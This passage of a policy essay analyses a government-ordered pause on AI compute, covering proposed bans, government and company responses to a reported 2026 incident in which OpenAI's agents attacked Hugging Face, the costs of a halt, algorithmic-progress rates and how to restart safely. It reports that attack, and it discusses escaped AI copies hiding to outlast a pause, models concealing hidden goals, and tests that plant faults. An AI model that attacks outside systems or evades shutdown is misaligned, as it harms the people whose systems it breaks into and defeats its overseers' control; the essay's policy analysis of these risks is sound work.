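*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders's office, describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements so that nobody builds superintelligence anywhere. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

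The Sanders-Casar ban has little chance while Trump is president, unless he changes his mind. Casar seems to be looking for something easier to pass. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would not create a pause mechanism, but it could give people more time to use one, because automated AI research shortens the time available. Sanders was still demanding the full ban in early December, when he called AI a national emergency in the Senate.

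### What governments did after the summer

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By early December governments had had more than four months to respond.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the disclosure | Response | What it requires of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | 2 | Lieu and Moran introduce their bill | Nothing unless it passes |
| 4 August | 14 | The White House discusses a review framework with AI companies | Participation is voluntary |
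| 3 September | 44 | Sanders and Casar announce their ban | Nothing unless it passes |
| 18 September | 59 | California's governor orders work on a shutoff | Nothing yet |
| Late September | About 70 | Trump holds a summit with AI leaders | Nothing by law |
| 9 November | 111 | Six countries and ten companies sign the Paris Call | Promises without deadlines |
| 23 November | 125 | The UN Secretary-General asks for a global framework | Nothing yet |
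| 30 November | 132 | Britain proposes the Manchester Compact | Nothing yet |

The White House framework grew out of an executive order Trump signed on 2 June, before the attack. It asked companies to let the government test their models' cyber abilities up to 30 days before wider release. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also urged the federal government to regulate AI more strictly, according to Cirrone (2026) in *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order*. Mousicos notes that Congress had passed no AI law by the end of October.

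The signatories of the Paris Call promise shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The six signatory governments have direct authority over less than a fifth of the world's compute. The alerts could still be useful, because OpenAI and Hugging Face spent days in July unaware that they were investigating the same attack.

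UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use his country's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The compact as he described it doesn't include a shutdown mechanism, though a commitment to human control could later become a reason to build one. The G20 is a good place to raise the idea because both the United States and China are members.

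China's public position leaves room for such an agreement. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control, and in 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of these statements commits China to switching off a data centre, and Chinese diplomats insist on every country's right to develop AI.

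The July warning led to proposals within days but almost no obligations within four months. That would be far too slow in a real emergency, but it is weak evidence of how governments would behave in one. The July attack did limited damage and was over before the public knew its source, so ministers had no urgent reason to impose anything. In June the US government took about a day to order Anthropic's models withdrawn, because officials were worried and already had a legal power they could interpret broadly enough to use. The two cases suggest that governments can act quickly on a warning if they have created the power to act beforehand.

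OpenAI acted faster than governments after the July attack. Under its new procedure, staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they can identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes, Axios reports. OpenAI believes the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A company can change its own rules on its own, but other companies and governments would have to agree to anything larger.

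### What a halt would cost the people ordering it

Leaders who order a global pause will be blamed for its costs, and if it works, nobody will see the catastrophe it prevented.

Investors could lose a lot of money in a pause. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion, 17% above the offer price, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, which implies a value of roughly $2.2 trillion. A year without industrial compute would wipe out most of the company's revenue for that year and a large part of its value. Chipmakers, cloud companies and many people's pensions would also lose value. More people would lose money in a halt as AI companies' market values grow.

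Armed forces would resist too. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Commanders who rely on such a system won't want to lose it in the middle of a war. They would also have a reason to oppose building Buterin's lock, because it would allow no exemption for armies. An exemption might win their support, but it would let the users Buterin worries about most keep their compute running.

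A halt would affect users within hours, and some of the people who told pollsters that AI is moving too fast would be angry when the services they use stopped.

But warnings from inside the companies add to the pressure for a pause. Common Dreams reports that Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September, saying both companies were racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, considered the risk from present models low but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. On 24 November Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

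These warnings carry weight because they come from people who have seen the models and whose careers depend on the industry. But officials can't easily act on unnamed employees' fears, especially when the employees disagree about the remedy. In response, OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Anthropic has also argued that companies and governments may need mechanisms, agreed on in advance, to slow or halt development.

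If companies keep their most dangerous models internal, stopping those models will disrupt customers very little. That makes an early, narrow halt politically easier than a general one, as long as officials know the models exist.

American competition law makes companies hesitate to pause together. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. A pause ordered by governments is less exposed to such lawsuits, because a company that obeys a legal order hasn't made a deal with its competitors.

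The Covid-19 pandemic showed that governments will sometimes accept enormous economic costs. Italy locked down the whole country in March 2020, and within about a month governments had told roughly half the world's population to stay at home. World output fell by about 3% that year. But most of those governments acted after people had seen Italian hospitals fill with patients. If an AI behaved well until it escaped, leaders would have nothing similar to show the public.

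### Whether rivalry has removed the choice

Some people think governments couldn't stop AI even if they wanted to. Muhammad Amir, an international relations researcher writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, challenges the more careful version of the pause proposal, in which agreed risk thresholds would trigger a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development. He argues that states increasingly see AI as a matter of survival, so they won't stop on trust. He says nuclear arms control is a useful precedent for setting rules but not for enforcing them, because inspectors can't examine an AI model the way they can examine a centrifuge hall.

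Amir's evidence includes China's response to American export controls. Within a year of tighter controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing advanced chips for a Huawei phone. The controls didn't stop China, but they may have slowed it considerably, since Huawei still makes only a small fraction of the AI computing power that Nvidia does. Inspectors can also see whether a large data centre is running without understanding the model.

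Amir still sees a role for restraints that benefit a country whatever its rivals do. His examples are keeping humans in charge of lethal force and setting up crisis lines between major powers. He points out that an army endangers itself first if it lets its own systems escalate a conflict without permission.

The same reasoning supports a halt once leaders fear losing control of their own AI. A misaligned system in an American data centre threatens the American government whether or not China stops, so shutting it down is no longer a concession to China. Amir's objection applies mainly while leaders see AI as a weapon they can control, though it also remains strong if they fear a rival's AI more than their own.

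Fear has changed the policies of hostile governments before. The United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958 without reaching a treaty when the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war in October 1962. The following June they agreed on a direct communications link, and in August they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The crisis made both leaders more willing to agree, and negotiators had already done much of the technical and diplomatic work. But the treaty still came more than nine months after the crisis. If Washington and Beijing started work on a compute pause only after an AI emergency began, they might be too late even if fear made them both sincerely want one.

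### Whether a standby pause excuses delay

Having a button might also make leaders less willing to stop early. Buterin answered Sanders's call for a moratorium by recommending a button for later, and a minister under pressure from investors could give the same answer every year. Developers might also take more risks. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act by saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", but the same reasoning supports this objection.

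Whether the mechanism helps overall depends on how likely governments would be to halt development early without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous AI is coming unless governments restrain development early. If they don't, a late halt works 5% of the time if they have to improvise it and 30% if the mechanism exists. Suppose also that the mechanism makes leaders half as likely to act early.

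| Chance of early restraint without the mechanism | Catastrophe avoided without it | Catastrophe avoided with it | How often a late halt must work for the mechanism to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 33.5% | More than 10% |
| 60% | 62% | 51% | More than 46% |

In the first row, leaders were unlikely to act early anyway, so the mechanism helps even though it makes them complacent. In the second row, it reduces safety overall. Governments in late 2026 look much more like those in the first row, since neither Washington nor Beijing is close to stopping frontier development. But even there, a mechanism that works less than a tenth of the time would do harm, so building one and leaving it untested could be worse than not having one.

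The choice is also less stark than it appears in the table, because an early ban on large training runs would need the same registry and inspectors as a standby pause, and having them would make the ban easier to propose. A standby mechanism encourages delay if it has no agreed trigger, because a leader can always say that the critical moment hasn't arrived. Governments should agree on the trigger when they fund the mechanism, before they know whose models will set it off.

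## Maintaining and ending the pause

A pause would weaken over time even if every state obeyed and inspectors found every escaped copy, because people could still think of more efficient training methods while the chips were off. If training methods become three times as efficient in a year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 33,000 next year to get an equally good result.

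Barnett quotes estimates of this algorithmic progress that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A 90% cut leaves a tenth of the compute, so better methods offset it once they are ten times as efficient. If methods improve *r*-fold each year, that takes

log 10 ÷ log *r* years.

A 99% cut lasts twice as long, because methods have to improve tenfold twice.

| Yearly improvement in methods | 90% cut offset after | 99% cut offset after |
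|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13.5 months |

If the amount developers can do with the same chips grows 3-fold a year, better methods would offset a 90% cut at about the time Buterin's longer pause ended. If it grows 60-fold a year, they would offset even a 99% cut soon after the first year. By the end of the second year, developers with 1% of the chips could do 36 times as much as they could with all of them when the pause began.

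### Where the estimates come from

The 3-fold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others, who fitted a statistical model to language models released between 2012 and 2023. The 60-fold figure comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). Scher scored models from 2023 to 2025 on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he measured how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach it fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was 57-fold.

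That average depends heavily on one score. In the results table of the full post, the compute needed to reach a score of 45 fell at a rate of about 30,000-fold a year, measured over less than seven months. Without that score, the average drops to about 25-fold. Scher expects about 20-fold overall, with a range from 2 to 200. A critic objected that developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks, but agreed that 3-fold was too low for what Scher was measuring.

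Scher measured catch-up, or how fast others can match a capability somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because developers can train a small model on a larger one's output. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities for 3% of its training compute. This shortcut doesn't produce a model better than the larger one. The high estimates are therefore a better guide to how soon someone with leftover or hidden chips could reproduce today's best model, while the lower estimates are a better guide to how soon they could surpass it. Governments that halt AI because of an existing model have to worry about the faster rate.

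Some researchers think even 3-fold is too high where compute is scarce. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without well-known innovations. Earlier work had credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but the team could account for less than 100-fold at small scale. Most of the remaining gain came from two changes that help more as compute grows, mainly the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In a later post, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates progress at about 1.6-fold a year if data and model size stay the same.

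If Gundlach and colleagues are right, people with few chips will gain less from new methods, and a pause will last longer. But their largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, and the compute left after a 99% cut could support runs a billion times larger. Their result is therefore weak evidence about runs of that size.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of 2-fold to 6-fold. In the Epoch AI article, Anson Ho, who led the study behind the 3-fold figure, now guesses 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He thinks much of the gain comes from better training data. Such data is stored in files, so people could keep using it throughout a pause.

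### Research with fewer chips

The offset times assume that research continues at its old pace. If it ran at a third of that pace, they would all triple.

Researchers need chips for experiments, so a halt should slow them down. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that only a lack of compute for experiments holds back better algorithms. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of task that AI can complete. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a different model and finds that a developer with a tenth of the compute would progress about six times more slowly than one whose compute stayed constant (the 80% range is 3.5 to 8). At that rate, a one-year pause would allow about two months of progress. In a similar model, a commenter on that post combined the 90% cut with an attack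 on the chip supply chain. This delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, but by only six months if the cut came just before the final training run would have finished.

Other evidence suggests that researchers could manage with much less compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined the experiments behind 36 innovations used in two leading open models. About half of the innovations would still have been possible with a limit of eight H100s, and a quarter needed almost no computation. The requirements are rising, and Barnett projects that the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. These figures leave out failed experiments, which may have used far more compute than the published ones. On the other hand, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that developers short of compute have more reason to try risky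 ideas that could save a lot of it.

The biggest uncertainty is whether AI systems doing research could make up for missing compute. Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that more labour cannot. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that there is a good chance it could, until a late stage. If governments also keep AI from doing the research, they can reasonably expect a 90% cut in compute to slow research several-fold, but not to stop it.

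### Restricting the research itself

Barnett thinks that to restrain AI for more than a few months, governments would need to put some limits on research or else keep lowering the limits on compute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. To give the same protection two years later, that limit would have to fall to about 10²³ if training became 3 times as efficient each year, and to about 3 × 10²⁰ if it became 60 times as efficient each year. The sixteen H100s that the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored could reach the lower of these limits in 15 hours.

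Besides interviewing researchers, inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they approve, which would suggest that somebody had broken the research ban. Barnett and colleagues rate two measures as technically ready: tracking key researchers and writing the ban into the rules that AI models follow. They expect defining the forbidden research and watching for it to take significant effort.

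Defining what to ban is hard because the same idea can make a model cheaper for a hospital to run and cheaper for a rogue developer to train. A ban would also be hard to enforce because satellites can't detect secret research by its heat, researchers can move abroad, and a state that refuses to open its classified programmes can't prove that they contain no AI research. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that few governments monitor algorithmic research, partly because they worry about harming innovation and lack the staff. A ban would also restrict what scientists may study and publish, which many people would oppose even in an emergency.

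A research ban would probably work best on large companies, which employ many of the relevant people and can't easily hide a research department. It would work much less well once AI could do the research, because officials can interview a few thousand scientists but not millions of AI agents.

### Whether progress would jump afterwards

Opponents of a pause argue that if factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas while it lasts, developers will be able to train far larger models as soon as it ends, and society will face years of progress within months. They call this stored-up potential an overhang.

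Suppose a pause lasts two years. If the world's stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, developers would have 11 times as much compute at the end. If methods also became 3 times as efficient each year, they would be 9 times as efficient by then, and effective compute would jump almost 100-fold. Two ordinary years would have brought at least as large an increase, but much more gradually. If chipmaking stopped and research ran at a third of its old pace during the pause, the jump would be only about 2-fold.

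Some versions of the overhang objection exaggerate how fast hardware improves. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* assumes that a dollar would buy 64 times as much compute after three years. Barnett's 2025 paper cites growth of about 1.3-fold a year in performance per dollar, or about 2.2-fold over three years. The post argues that a pause would hold back several inputs at once, including people entering the field, so developers would still face shortages when it ended.

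History offers little support for the objection. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts concludes that there are none. A discussion of that article identified one possible exception, the growth of the US navy between the world wars. But few technologies let people stockpile the main input and then put all of it to use within days. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts expects progress after a pause to fall between a full catch-up and a return to the old pace, but doesn't specify where.

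Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chip production. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on new AI chips. They rate the technology for confirming that a factory has shut down as ready, since electricity use and satellite images would show whether it was running. Only dozens of factories make advanced chips, but many of them also supply phones and other products, so they would often have to stay open while inspectors checked what they were making. Governments would need to agree on production limits early, because a state that expects a pause has a reason to stockpile chips first.

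They could also restart in stages. If they began with 10% of compute and doubled it every three months, with tests before each step, a full restart would take a year. From 1% it would take 21 months. In 1975, after a voluntary halt to some gene-splicing experiments, biologists similarly agreed to resume with stricter laboratories for the riskier work.

Buterin's lock can't restart chips in stages because its signatures work on every chip or none. The signing bodies could sign for one week in ten, which would allow 10% of normal compute on average. But every cluster would have full power during that week, and a developer could resume the same training run each time. Inspectors and data-centre operators would have to manage a staged restart.

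### What to do with the time

*d/acc* says the value of one or two years "should not be overstated", but Buterin must have meant "understated", because he next says that a wartime year is worth a hundred complacent ones.

The Covid-19 vaccines are a fair test of how much emergency effort can speed up research. Regulators authorised one about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years, and a decade was more typical. Emergency development was therefore roughly four to eleven times as fast, though it drew on decades of earlier research.

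Adding people to a project speeds up only the work they can do in parallel. If 10% of the work has to be done in sequence, extra staff can make the project at most ten times faster, and a hundredfold speedup requires that share to be 1% or less. For alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, the share is probably above 1%, since researchers often need the result of one experiment to design the next.

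Buterin's claim is more plausible for work that governments would otherwise never do. A frightened government might register every chip and secure its power stations within a year, after putting this off for decades. A research ban would also free thousands of AI researchers to work on safety, though some of what they learned might help them build stronger models later.

Containment work needs people more than chips. People could search for escaped copies, repair vulnerable servers, improve the shutdown system, and finish the tools for checking which model a chip is running. Studying an existing model also takes fairly little compute. A thousand H100s could hold about 60 copies of a terabyte-sized model, so researchers could test them and examine their internals.

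Researchers would struggle to show that a new training method produces a well-behaved frontier model, because doing so would require the kind of training run the pause forbids. They could test the method on small models, but some faults may appear only in capable ones. This is the best argument for pausing late, when there is a capable model to study, but waiting conflicts with the need to pause before such a model can escape.

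### Evidence for a restart

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting restrictions only after alignment researchers have a track record of solving problems over several years and experts agree that their methods work. They also want strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models. Buterin's pause of one or two years is too short to build such a record, so governments would have to extend the pause or accept weaker evidence.

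Weaker evidence might be enough to end the pause if a single model had caused the alarm. Investigators could find the fault, reproduce it, show that a correction removes it, and account for the model's copies. If the alarm came from a general advance in AI capabilities, they would need a way to detect hidden goals in models that behave well.

A blind test would help show whether investigators could reliably detect faulty models. An independent team could secretly train faults into 20 models, mix these with sound ones, and ask the investigators to identify the faulty models. If they found all 20 without flagging any sound models, that would support a detection rate of at least 86%, with 95% confidence. Natural faults might still be harder to find than planted ones.

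Developers shouldn't certify their own models, because they would lose money every day the pause continued. An international panel could certify them instead, with access to weights and logs and a duty to publish its reasons, including any dissent. Each major power would probably also want its own inspectors to repeat the tests. Under Buterin's scheme, any one of the three signing bodies could still block the restart unless a treaty obliged it to sign.

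### Ending too late or too early

Exemptions could end a pause in practice before anyone decides to end it. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. By the time it lifted the halt in December 2017, it had exempted ten of the 21 projects it had stopped. If a compute pause cut use by 90%, and exempt essential services started with 3% of the world's compute and increased their share by a tenth each month, they would use the entire remaining 10% after about 13 months. Governments could prevent this by fixing the total amount of exempt compute, so that a new exemption had to replace an old one.

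A temporary halt can also become permanent. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season and to review the decision by 1990. The ban is still in force because lifting it takes a three-quarters majority. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019. An AI pause with no agreed way to end it would give states the same reason to leave.

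Nuclear testing shows how suddenly a halt can collapse. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union secretly prepared new tests, resumed on 1 September 1961, and exploded the largest bomb in history two months later. Restarting idle data centres would take less preparation, so inspectors should stay in them until the pause ends.

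An end date that governments could extend only by a new vote would make a permanent halt less likely and give impatient states a reason to wait. But any AI in hiding could also learn from that date how long it had to survive. The authorities should therefore keep searching after the restart and be ready to stop the chips again.
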